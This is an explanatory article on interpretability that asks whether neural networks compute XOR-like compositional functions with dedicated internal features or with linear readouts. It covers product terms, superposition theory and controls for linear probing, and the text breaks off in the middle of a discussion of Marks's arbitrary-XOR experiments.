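# Internal structure or linear readout: how to tell how a neural network computes a compositional function

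## XOR, linear readouts and the two explanations

A compositional function is one that people can specify by combining simpler functions. For example, whether a picture shows a red square depends on colour and shape, and the capital of the country where a landmark stands can be found by identifying the country and then its capital. Artificial neural networks answer many questions of this kind correctly, but a correct answer doesn't show how the network computed it. The network may have computed an intermediate result, such as the country, and then used it. Or its last stage may have produced the answer as a weighted sum of features that were present for other reasons. Researchers who study the internal workings of trained networks have several tests for distinguishing these two explanations, and neuroscientists face the same question with brain recordings.

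Exclusive or (XOR) is the smallest function that shows the difference between the two explanations. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

### Layers, activations and readouts

A feedforward network, the simplest kind, is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each weighted sum, together with its constant and nonlinear function, is called a unit, or neuron. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Without the nonlinear function, several layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted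 sums is another weighted sum.

*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, explains that the layers between input and output are called "hidden" because the training examples specify only what the output layer should produce. The learning algorithm has to find a use for the other layers. Two networks that fit the same examples equally well can therefore represent quite different things in their hidden layers.

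A feature here is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as "contains the word *not*". A linear readout is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. The last layer of a network computes one, and for a yes-or-no answer the network compares the result with a threshold. Researchers also fit their own linear readouts to recorded activations. These readouts, called linear probes, are not part of the network.

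A linear readout gives each feature a fixed weight, so the value of one feature cannot change the effect of another. Computing XOR requires the effect of b to depend on a, because raising b should raise the output when a is 0 and lower it when a is 1.

### Why no weighted sum of a and b gives XOR

Write the readout as s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c. Adding the scores for the two inputs on which XOR is 0 gives

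s(0,0) + s(1,1) = w₁ + w₂ + 2c,

and adding the scores for the two inputs on which XOR is 1 gives

s(0,1) + s(1,0) = w₁ + w₂ + 2c.

The two pairs have the same total score whatever the weights. If a threshold t separated the pairs, both scores in the first would be below t and both scores in the second would be at least t. The first total would then be less than 2t and the second at least 2t, so the totals could not be equal. Therefore, no choice of weights lets a threshold separate the pairs.

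We can see the same fact by drawing the four inputs as the corners of a square. The two corners where XOR is 0 lie at the ends of one diagonal, and the two where it is 1 lie at the ends of the other. The diagonals cross, so no straight line can separate the two pairs. In other words, XOR is not linearly separable. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of an online course on neural networks, reports that fourteen of the sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs are linearly separable; the exceptions are XOR and its negation.

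How closely a weighted sum can match XOR depends on the criterion. *Deep Feedforward Networks* derives that the weighted sum with the smallest squared error has both weights at zero and outputs 0.5 for every input. A classifier can do better because its output only has to be on the correct side of a threshold. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to a + b gives OR, which agrees with XOR on three of the four inputs and is wrong on (1,1). No linear classifier gets all four right, so the maximum accuracy is 75% when the inputs are equally frequent.

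The best accuracy a linear classifier can reach on XOR depends on how often each input combination occurs. The classifier can get any three of the four combinations right, because the four functions that differ from XOR on a single input are all among the fourteen separable ones. Its accuracy is highest when the combination it gets wrong is the rarest. If that combination makes up 5% of the data, a linear readout of a and b alone can reach 95%, so an accuracy of 90% is not evidence of anything beyond a and b.

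Training also does not necessarily reach the highest accuracy a single unit can achieve. *The XOR Problem* runs the classical learning rule for a single unit through the four cases a hundred times. The rule corrects the weights after every mistake, but each correction undoes an earlier one, so in each of the last ten rounds the unit gets every case wrong when it comes up.

### The product term

One extra ingredient removes the obstacle. For binary inputs,

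a XOR b = a + b − 2ab.

For binary inputs a and b, XOR equals a + b − 2ab. This expression is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. It is a weighted sum of a, b and the product ab, so a linear readout with access to all three can compute XOR exactly.

Other features can replace the product ab. Any function of two binary inputs can be written in exactly one way as c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab, with four coefficients for the four input cases. Any feature whose c₃ is not zero will work, which means any feature that is not just a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant. For example, OR is a + b − ab, so XOR is 2·OR − a − b.

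In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) showed that a network with no hidden units can solve XOR if it is given a third input that is on exactly when the first two, a and b, are both on. Without that input, a single hidden unit can do the same job. It receives a and b with weights of 1, switches on only when their sum exceeds 1.5, and connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The inputs a and b also connect directly to the output unit, with weights of 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and uses the hidden unit's output in the same way as a and b.

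The separability result is part of a larger theory in Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They studied machines in which a layer of units feeds a single weighted sum, and they defined the order of a function as the number of inputs the best-connected unit has to connect to. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) restates their first theorem, that any such machine can be rewritten as a thresholded weighted sum of products of inputs without increasing the order, and gives x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ as an example of the conversion. The best-known theorem concerns parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on. XOR is parity with two inputs. Parity of n inputs has order n, so at least one unit must connect to every input.

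The proof starts by averaging the machine's score over all reorderings of its inputs. The averaged score depends only on how many inputs are on, and it is a polynomial in that number. Parity flips each time the number goes up by one, from 0 to n, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. Its degree must therefore be at least n, and only the product of all n inputs can supply a term of that degree. If the score is to be at least 1 for odd counts and at most 0 for even ones, the weight on that product must be at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ in absolute value, which is 2 for XOR and more than half a million for twenty inputs.

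Rumelhart and colleagues credit Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a large enough hidden layer can always recode the inputs so that the output unit can produce the correct output. The book did not prove that networks with hidden layers cannot compute XOR, although popular accounts often present it as a proof that neural networks in general cannot. In 1969, however, nobody had a dependable rule for training the hidden layer.

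### A network with two hidden units

*Deep Feedforward Networks* gives a complete ReLU network for XOR that is small enough to run by hand:

y = relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1).

| a | b | relu(a + b) | relu(a + b − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The left-hand unit counts how many inputs are on. The right-hand unit is 1 only when both are on, so it computes AND, which equals the product ab for binary inputs. The output layer subtracts twice the AND from the count, giving XOR as a + b − 2ab. Neither unit computes XOR, so XOR exists as a single quantity only after this subtraction.

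Still, a researcher who recorded the two hidden units and trained a linear probe for XOR would get 100% accuracy. The probe would find the weights 1 and −2, because the network's output layer uses those weights. A linear probe can therefore decode XOR perfectly from a hidden layer that contains no XOR unit.

Other networks compute XOR from different intermediate functions. *The XOR Problem* builds one whose hidden units compute OR and NAND (the negation of AND), with an output unit that fires when both are on. The textbook uses hand-picked weights and warns that training would not usually produce such clean integers. In a trained network, the intermediate functions may be spread over many units and are not labeled.

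### The explanations stated exactly

Suppose a network gives the right answer for XOR. According to the dedicated-feature explanation, some layer before the output computes a XOR b and represents it in its activations, and later computation uses that value. According to the readout explanation, the hidden activations represent a, b and a product term or its equivalent, all present for other reasons, and the output layer weights them so that their sum gives XOR. In that case, no earlier layer computes XOR for a later one to use.

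A slightly larger task makes the contrast visible. Take the parity of three inputs, a, b and c. One network can compute x = a XOR b with the two units above, pass x and c on, and apply the same construction again:

y = relu(x + c) − 2·relu(x + c − 1).

Another network can work from the count s = a + b + c in a single hidden layer:

y = relu(s) − 2·relu(s − 1) + 2·relu(s − 2).

For s = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this gives the correct outputs, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the two networks agree on all eight inputs. The stepwise network represents a XOR b as a dedicated feature, x, and changing x from 0 to 1 flips the answer. The count network has no such feature. Its hidden units respond identically to (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) because both have a count of 2, but a XOR b is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, so no probe of any kind could recover a XOR b from the hidden units.

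In the readout explanation, the output layer combines features that exist for other reasons. The two-unit network fits this only partly, because its output layer combines the hidden units but the AND unit is there only because XOR requires it. The network with a third input, in the example from Rumelhart and colleagues, fits better because the conjunction is supplied from outside and the output layer only uses it. Large networks trained on many things probably contain many features of both kinds, so finding that the last layer combines features does not show where those features came from.

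A network may also have done something cruder than either, and stored the cases it met in training. In a lookup table of this kind one unit responds to each stored combination and the output layer adds up the units whose combinations have the answer 1. For XOR, two units are enough:

y = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a).

The left-hand unit responds only to (1,0) and the right-hand unit only to (0,1), like entries in a lookup table. But the same formula is also the absolute difference between a and b, which looks like a reasonable rule for telling whether two things differ. With only four possible inputs, all seen in training, we can't distinguish the rule from the table. The distinction is meaningful only when the training data leave out some combinations.

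*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tests whether networks solve a visual task by lookup or by composition. A network sees four images of two shapes each. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network must pick out the image that breaks this rule. It could compare each image with stored templates that encode only the conjunction, or it could detect "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results. If it detects them separately, a researcher should be able to find a subset of the weights that handles "inside" but not "touching", and removing that subset should harm the first judgement much more than the second. If it relies on templates, removal should harm both alike. Lepori and colleagues found separable subsets in many of the vision and language models they examined, though most models did not divide the task perfectly. The rule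 is an AND, which a network can apply by putting a threshold on the sum of the two detectors, so the experiment tests for the parts of a compositional solution but not for whether anything beyond a readout combines them.

### What would count as an internal concept

The dedicated-feature explanation gives four working criteria. The combination should be decodable from activations before the output. The same readout should still find it when other properties of the input change. The feature should extend to combinations of familiar parts that were absent from training. And the network should use the feature, so that changing its value changes what the network does next.

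A unit's activation can be exactly a XOR b while its outgoing weights are all zero. Such a unit can satisfy the first three criteria as well as any feature could, yet deleting it changes nothing. Under the definitions used here it is an incidental feature, which seems right because it explains none of the network's answers. Such features may be common, since researchers have decoded XORs of apparently unrelated properties from language models. When the outgoing weights are not zero, it is harder to establish that a feature is unused. In the online discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter proposed that early layers compute many combinations before it is settled which ones the text will require. A feature with no effect on one set of inputs could then matter on another, so a claim that the network does not use it holds only for the inputs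 tested.

The opposite difficulty arises when a combination has a meaning of its own. XOR is also the relation "different", and its negation is "same". If a stands for "the left shape is red" and b for "the right shape is red", then a XOR b is true when exactly one of them is red, which is a natural thing to notice about a scene. If d equals a XOR b, then b equals a XOR d, so the algebra doesn't determine which of the three is derived from the others. A network whose basic features were a and d would have to compute b from a product term. Which feature counts as the combination depends on what the network computes earlier and reuses, which the truth table doesn't show.

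Truth may be an example. A sentence with "not" in it is true when the same sentence without "not" is false, so its truth is an XOR of the underlying fact and the presence of "not". A participant in the same discussion suggested that some XORs, including truth, are better thought of as basic features because they are so useful to compute. That usefulness is a reason to expect a dedicated feature, but the tests are still needed because a last layer can also assemble a meaningful combination from its parts.

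### Is the difference only one of layer?

A sceptic may reply that there is no real contrast between the two explanations, because every unit in a network applies a nonlinear function to a readout of the layer before it. The value x in the stepwise parity network is the same weighted sum, count minus twice AND, that the two-unit network outputs. If the parity network ended at that sum, x would be a linear readout instead of a dedicated feature, even though the weights that compute it would be the same. On this view, every function is a readout of something, and the two explanations differ only in where they place the step that combines the parts.

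The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that we can't tell whether a value is a concept from the weights that produce it. For a network that computes XOR and then stops, the only question left is whether the hidden layer already held the answer in a form that something else could use. But where the network assembles XOR affects its behaviour in ways that experiments can detect. If a XOR b exists partway through and several later computations use it, changing it should change all of them together, and a new task that depends on it needs only one more weight. If the last layer assembles XOR separately for each output, a second output that needs XOR requires its own set of weights on the same parts, and learning one need not help with the other. The two explanations also predict different results for combinations left out of training.

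The table sets out what each explanation leads one to expect. The entries are tendencies, and each has exceptions.

| Test | Dedicated feature | Readout of other features | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, with controls | Succeeds beyond what the known parts allow | Succeeds if a product term is present | Succeeds on stored cases |
| Training a decoder in one condition, testing in another | Accuracy holds | Accuracy often drops | Accuracy drops |
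| Held-out combinations | Correct if the parts are familiar | Correct only if weights from seen cases carry over | Guesses, or copies the nearest stored case |
| Change over training | Feature strengthens as performance improves | Weights change more than hidden features do | Seen cases come right well before new ones |
| Intervention | Changing the value changes the answer accordingly | No single earlier value to change | Changes affect single cases |

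Errors on held-out combinations are the easiest of these results to over-interpret, because a system with compositional parts can also make them. Lepori and colleagues describe a system that represents colour and shape separately but still calls a blue circle red because it has a strong prior towards red.

### The older dispute

Philosophers and cognitive scientists debated a version of this question long before large language models existed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought requires representations with combinatorial structure, in which complex symbols literally contain simpler ones, and that connectionism (the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks) was not committed to such representations. Their main evidence was systematicity: people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. *Systematicity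 redux* describes the resulting dilemma. A network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, but one that explains it by building in symbols is no alternative to the symbolic theory. Paul Smolensky, David Chalmers, Jordan Pollack and others responded with working models. Smolensky's binds each item to its role by multiplying two vectors, an operation related to the product term. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether such models met the challenge. Other critics questioned the premise, because people themselves often depart from compositional and logical ideals. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) takes up the dispute with current language models and finds that even a single model does not always work the same way. When a model answers two-step questions correctly, the intermediate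 value can be detected in its activations for some questions but not for others.

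## Working out what a readout could build from features already present

Before looking for a dedicated XOR feature, an investigator should estimate how well a linear readout could do without one. If a layer produces product terms as a by-product, an XOR probe will succeed whether or not the network uses XOR itself. The number of product terms produced this way depends mainly on the layer's width and how many features are active at once.

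### Product terms that nobody trained for

A ReLU unit that receives a with weight 1 and b with weight −1 outputs relu(a − b), which is 1 for the input (1,0) and 0 for the other three. This output equals a − ab, so it contains a product term, and a readout can form XOR as b − a + 2·relu(a − b).

For any function h of two binary inputs a and b, the coefficient of ab is h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(0,0). For a unit relu(w₁a + w₂b) without a constant, this is zero when the two weights have the same sign and −min(|w₁|, |w₂|) when the signs differ. If the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, about half the units contain a product term. A constant, or input from other active features, shifts the point where a unit switches on and can give the remaining units a product term too.

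Superposition has the same effect. A layer in superposition stores or computes more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so many features share each neuron. When two features feed the same neuron, one can determine whether the neuron is on, and so whether the other has any effect, even if the two are unrelated in meaning. In the post *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Adam Newgas imagines a network whose task requires ANDs within each of two separate groups of features. Spreading every computation over all the neurons averages out errors, so both groups may use the whole layer. A researcher could then read out the XOR of one feature from each group, although the task doesn't require it.

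### The universal-AND problem

The universal-AND problem concerns how many product terms one layer can supply. Given m binary features, at most s of which are 1 on any input, a single layer of ReLU units must produce activations from which a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair to within an error ε. The obvious solution gives each pair its own unit, relu(a + b − 1), which takes 4,950 units for 100 features.

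*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proved that far fewer units are enough when m is very large and s is fixed. In its construction, each unit receives a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a constant of −1, so it switches on when at least two features in its subset are active. To read a AND b, the readout averages the units that receive both. Some of these units switch on wrongly, for instance when a is active together with a third feature in the subset. But only a small share of them receive any particular third feature, so the average stays close to the right value. The required width grows only as a power of log m, divided by ε². If the features are already in superposition, it grows roughly as √m.

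The exponent is eight, which matters at realistic sizes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate that the eighth power of log₂ m is about 25 billion for a million features. That is a twentieth of the 500 billion pairs. For 100 features the same expression gives 3.8 million, far more than the 4,950 units of the obvious solution. The formula leaves out constant factors, so neither figure predicts the actual number of units needed, but the theorem clearly guarantees no savings for small networks.

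The paper's theorem about layers that nobody designed matters more to an investigator. Hänni and colleagues showed that a wide enough layer with random Gaussian weights and no constants also makes every pairwise AND readable. For a given pair, the readout puts a positive weight on units where the two features' weights have the same sign and a negative weight on units where they have opposite signs. When both features are active, the same-sign units respond more strongly on average, and the readout is scaled so that the difference equals 1. When at most one is active, the two groups' contributions cancel on average. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√d for d units, so halving it takes about four times the width.

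They concluded that a probe can detect concepts that a network never uses, and suggested that this might explain the XORs of unrelated properties that researchers had decoded from language models. (The next section covers Fabien Roger's experiment with random networks.) Shi and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on limited data would find its readouts, because they are calculated from the layer's weights.

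Computing XOR from AND loses some accuracy. If a readout recovers a, b and ab each to within ε, then a + b − 2ab is within 4ε of the correct value, so a threshold of 0.5 gives correct answers when ε is below 1/8.

### What trained toy models learn

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the universal-AND problem to see whether training would produce such a solution. "Compressed computation" means computing more functions than there are neurons. The standard run had 100 inputs with exactly three active, 1,000 ReLU units and a trainable linear readout for every pair. The network did not learn the sparse construction. Each unit received every input, with one of only two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. Even with 4,950 units, enough for one per pair, training did not produce a separate unit for each pair.

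For any two inputs a and b, the units fall into four classes. Units in class A have the positive weight on both inputs, and units in class C have the negative weight on both. Units in class B1 have the positive weight on a and the negative weight on b, and units in class B2 have the reverse. With a constant of 0.05 and no other inputs active, their activations are as follows.

| Class | Neither active | Only a active | Only b active | Both active |
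|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four classes with independent response patterns are enough to produce any function of a and b:

a AND b = 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C

a = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C

a XOR b = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

(Newgas calls the inputs v₁ and v₂, and the printed formula for v₁ has B1 and B2 the other way round, which gives v₂.)

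The network learned these classes for AND, but a readout can also build XOR from them without extra neurons. XOR does need larger weights than a alone. The norm (length) of the weight vector is √(4² + (8/3)² + 4² + (8/3)²) ≈ 6.8 for a alone and √((20/3)² + (20/3)² + (40/3)²) ≈ 16.3 for XOR. The gap is wider if the norm is computed over individual neurons instead of classes, because XOR's largest coefficient is on class C, which has only about a sixteenth of the neurons.

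The difference affects what a probe learns when both readouts fit its training data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a only on inputs where b is 0. On those inputs a and a XOR b are identical, so both readouts fit perfectly. Most probes are regularised, meaning that training penalises large weights, usually in proportion to their squared norm. The squared norm is 46 for a and 267 for XOR. The perfect fit with the smallest squared norm puts 10/3 on A and B1 and −10/3 on B2 and C. On the unseen inputs, it gives 0 for (0,1) and 0.83 for (1,1), so it follows a. This calculation ignores interference from other active inputs. Newgas notes that penalising the absolute size of the weights instead can reverse the preference for some ratios of the two weight values.

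When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern, so that pattern did not require a trained first layer. The loss was worse by a constant factor. With ten or more active inputs, some networks output roughly 0.4(a + b) for each pair instead of using product terms.

Training does not always lead to shared neurons, however. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, and it did better than a network that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to a connection that carried the inputs past the hidden layer and mixed extra linear terms into the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed that connection. The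 network then learned only half the functions when trained on squared error. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. A solution that ignores half the functions had 28 times as much loss. Each function used five to seven units, and each unit helped compute ten to twelve functions. When the researchers moved the activations caused by one input onto the units belonging to another, the network's strongest output was for the second input in every pair tested. The network therefore uses these features, even though they share neurons, so sharing neurons doesn't make a feature incidental.

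Product terms that a network has learned for a task may also be recognisable from its weights. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on Boolean formulas and found that inputs joined by AND in a formula came to feed the same set of neurons far more often than by chance. A layer with random weights also has product terms, but its weights don't show this pattern. As the formulas grew, the network ran out of room for these sets and its accuracy fell sharply.

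### Storing a feature and being able to read it

So far, the readout could easily recover a and b. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same thing. Features are linearly represented if the activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. They are linearly accessible if, for each feature, some fixed weighted sum of the activations recovers its value to within a set error. Representation doesn't guarantee access, because a readout for one feature also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

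Linear access requires more width than storage. Suppose there are m features and at most k of them are active at once. If the decoder may be nonlinear, a width of about k·log(m/k) is enough to recover all of them. For linear readouts, k²·log m is enough, and the width can't be much smaller, because Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to (k²/log k)·log(m/k). With ten times as many active features, storage takes about ten times the width and linear access nearly a hundred times. Adding a constant and an activation function to the probe hardly helps. In both cases m can be exponentially large compared with the width, so the width mainly limits how many features can be active together. Product terms add to that number. Ten active features have 45 active pairs, and by the k² rule a layer that made all 55 readable might need thirty times the width required for the ten alone.

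Perfect probe accuracy does not show that a network can use a feature in further computation. Hänni and colleagues construct two features that a linear readout separates perfectly but by tiny margins, and prove that no further ReLU layer can make their AND linearly separable. If a readout recovers both values to within a small error, two additional neurons are enough to make the AND linearly separable.

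AND is also easier than XOR because a probe can give a yes-or-no answer by comparing a + b with 1.5, without a product term. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate the width at which threshold readouts get every pairwise AND right when the feature directions and the active features are random. As log k becomes negligible beside log m, this width approaches 2 to 16 times k·log m, depending on how the threshold is set and how strictly errors are counted. It grows with k instead of k² because the readouts have to work only for typical inputs, whereas Garg and colleagues require them to work for every input. At realistic sizes, log k still matters and the multiples are mostly larger. For a million features with ten active, the full formulas give a width of roughly 1,400 to 2,600 for all 500 billion ANDs, which is 10 to 19 times k·log m. No width is enough for XOR,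 because no threshold on a weighted sum of a and b computes it. An accurate probe is therefore evidence of a product term for XOR, provided that the four input combinations are about equally common, but not for AND.

### Where the free supply runs out

One hundred features have 4,950 pairwise products, 161,700 three-way products and 3,921,225 four-way products. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of a constant and 2ⁿ − 1 products, counting each single bit as a product, so a readout would need 1,048,575 features to produce every function of 20 bits exactly. Fewer products matter when inputs are sparse, because a product is always 0 if it has more factors than there are active features.

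A counting argument also limits how many chosen features a network can compute. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers a network design that can compute any chosen list of pairwise ANDs, depending on its parameters. The parameters have to specify the list, and a layer of n neurons has only about n² of them, so the network can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, though it can store exponentially many. This bound doesn't apply to a random layer that makes all pairs readable, because the choice of pairs is specified in the readout's weights, not in the layer.

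The coefficients grow as well. The parity of three bits is

a + b + c − 2(ab + ac + bc) + 4abc,

and every further factor doubles the coefficient again. If a readout recovers each product to within ε, the error in the parity of k bits can reach ε·(3ᵏ − 1)/2, which is 4ε for XOR, 13ε for three bits and about 29,500ε for ten. Because the error of a random layer falls only as 1/√d, ten-bit parity assembled in this way could take some 50 million times as many units as XOR. That is a worst case for one particular recipe, but there are theorems showing that other recipes based on fixed features run into exponential growth too.

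Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, allow any N features with values between −1 and 1, provided that they are fixed before anyone knows which k of the n input bits matter. The readout's weight vector can have a norm of at most B. They prove that if k is at most n/16, there is a set of k bits for which the loss of the best readout is at least

1/2 − √N·B / (2ᵏ·√2),

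where a readout that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. The bound rules out a loss of zero unless N·B² is at least 4ᵏ/2. For three bits that is only 32, so the theorem is no obstacle. For 21 bits it is about 2.2 trillion, and either the number of features or the size of the weights has to be enormous.

The proof uses the fact that different parities are uncorrelated when the inputs are uniformly random. The squared correlations of any one feature with all the parities therefore add up to at most 1. There are at least 16ᵏ ways to choose the k bits, so a typical parity has almost no correlation with any given feature. A fixed set of features might include one particular parity by luck, but it can't include them all.

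The bound does not apply to trained features, and Daniely and Malach also prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns these parities when the k relevant bits are all equal in half the examples. This makes each relevant bit correlate with the answer, and the first training step gives some hidden units roughly equal weights on exactly those bits. The output layer then computes parity from units that respond to the count, much like the three-bit count network in the previous section. Without this correlation, the relevant bits are hard to find for methods that look for bits correlated with the answer. As Barak and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, a wrong guess at the set of bits does not reveal which bits in it were right. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) reports the common belief that methods that tolerate noise need computation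 that grows as n to a power proportional to k.

An earlier theorem by Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, concerns a simpler target than parity, a single ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs. To approximate it with random features, either the number of features or their weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Approximate is Good Enough*, by Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), shows that the number of features must grow exponentially however large the weights are. Yehudai and Shamir also show that random features can match any polynomial of a fixed degree, such as a pairwise product, which has degree two. The number of units needed is polynomial in the number of inputs, although the exponent in their bound rises with the square of the degree. The limits on random features also apply to networks trained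 in the kernel regime, where the hidden features barely change.

### A rule for estimating the cost

To apply this, one can write the function as a weighted sum of products, then compare the length of the longest product and the size of the largest coefficient with the width of the layer and the number of features active at once.

| Function | What a readout needs | Assembly from existing features |
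|---|---|---|
| AND, OR or majority of a few features, as a yes-or-no answer | A threshold on their sum | Expected, even without product terms |
| XOR or equality of two features | One product term | Plausible in any wide nonlinear layer with few active features |
| An arbitrary function of three or four features | Up to 4 or 11 product terms | Possible if inputs are sparse; compare with a random layer of the same width |
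| Parity of many bits, or an arbitrary function of many bits | Exponentially many features or very large weights | Too costly unless training has produced suitable features |

As an exception to the last row, ten-bit parity needs only ten hidden units if each responds to the count of exactly those ten bits. A random layer is very unlikely to contain such units, but a pretrained model might have learned to count the same bits for another purpose. The theorems cover features fixed without regard to the task, so before ruling out a readout, an investigator should check whether the layer already encodes a count or another summary from which the function is easy to build.

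## Decoding the function from activations, with controls

The most direct way to look for a XOR b inside a network is to record the activations of one layer and train a linear probe to predict a XOR b from them. The hard part is choosing the data and baselines, because a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to XOR.

### How to run the test

In a 2024 experiment, Samuel Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter language model, and 3,000 short statements about where cities are, half of which contain the word "not". Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Let a be 1 for "Alice" and b be 1 for "not". Then a XOR b is 1 for Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones. This grouping has no obvious use in predicting text.

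The four combinations of a and b should be equally common, because otherwise the best accuracy without a product term isn't 75%. Other properties should be balanced too, because if the statements with a XOR b = 1 were mostly about Norwegian cities, a probe could detect Norway instead of XOR.

The next step is to choose where to record activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a separate list of activations for each token at each layer. These activations depend only on the text up to that token, so the probe needs a token that comes after both words. Marks used the full stop at the end, at layer 14 of 40. If the network's own output is XOR, probing the last hidden layer is uninformative, because a good probe has to succeed there. A researcher who tries every layer should use separate validation data to choose one, because the best of forty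 scores is likely to be too high by luck.

The probe then needs test data that it can't have memorised. Each token has 5,120 activations per layer in LLaMA-2-13B, and Marks trained on 80% of the statements, or 2,400. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, including random ones, so only its accuracy on unseen statements is informative. Closely related examples also have to be in the same set, training or test. A statement and its negation share nearly all their words but have opposite truth values. Marks gave both the same speaker, so they also have opposite values of a XOR b. If only one of them is in the training set, a probe that memorises words will tend to get the other wrong and can score below 50%.

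The baseline of 75% assumes that the layer encodes a and b perfectly. If a probe can read a perfectly but b only with accuracy p, a readout without a product term reaches about (0.5 + p)/2, because its accuracy is p for one value of a and 50% for the other. For p = 0.9, that is 70%. With 600 test statements, the standard error near 75% is about 1.8 percentage points, so a score of 78% would be only weak evidence of beating the baseline.

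Some researchers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, instead of accuracy. For XOR, the baseline is 0.5 for AUROC and 0.75 for accuracy. Any weighted sum of a and b gives the two classes equal total scores, so the scores of one class lie between those of the other or coincide with them. A positive example therefore scores higher in exactly half the comparisons, counting each tie as half.

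Two further baselines give the probe a different input, either activations from a copy of the network with random weights or only word counts from the text. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) tried both on probes for properties such as toxicity. Word counts alone did well on some standard datasets, where the same telltale words appear in the training and test texts.

### The arbitrary-XOR claim

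Marks's experiment grew out of a disagreement about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a model's representation of truth without labelled examples. CCS presents each question once with each possible answer, such as "true" and "false". It then subtracts the mean activation for each answer, so that a probe can't simply detect which answer is present. In a critique of the method, researchers at Google DeepMind added an irrelevant word, either "banana" or "shed", to the prompts, and CCS detected that word instead of truth.

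Rohin Shah, a member of the team, explained in an online discussion that the subtraction removes the feature "has *true*" but leaves "has *true*" XOR "has *banana*", which the model also encodes linearly. He suggested that models might encode XORs linearly by default because separate directions for a, b and a XOR b let later layers read any Boolean function of a and b linearly.

Marks found this implausible and set out to prove Shah wrong. The strong version of the claim, which Marks called "representation of arbitrary XORs", is that whenever a language model linearly encodes two features, it also linearly encodes their XOR. Shah had only guessed that this was common. One reason for doubt was that such XORs should make probes fail when conditions change, but probes often keep working. Another was the number of additional features the claim implies, which for 20 basic features is 190 if it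 applies only to pairs and more than a million if it also applies to XORs of XORs.

The experiments supported Shah. Linear probes for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" were perfect or nearly perfect on unseen statements. The same was true of probes for the other XORs Marks tried, including ones where the name came at the end and ones where random text was followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

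But the XOR features were less salient than the features they combine. Marks computed the principal components of the activations, which are the directions of greatest variation, ranked by how much the activations vary along each. "Not" appeared along the first component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. This is consistent with Newgas's toy model, in which an XOR readout needed larger weights.

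Marks also repeated the test after subtracting the mean of the negated statements from each negated statement, and likewise for the plain ones. This step makes "not" undecodable by a linear probe, but the probes for XOR still worked. A little algebra shows why this is stronger evidence than the first result. Suppose the activations are

au + bv + abw,

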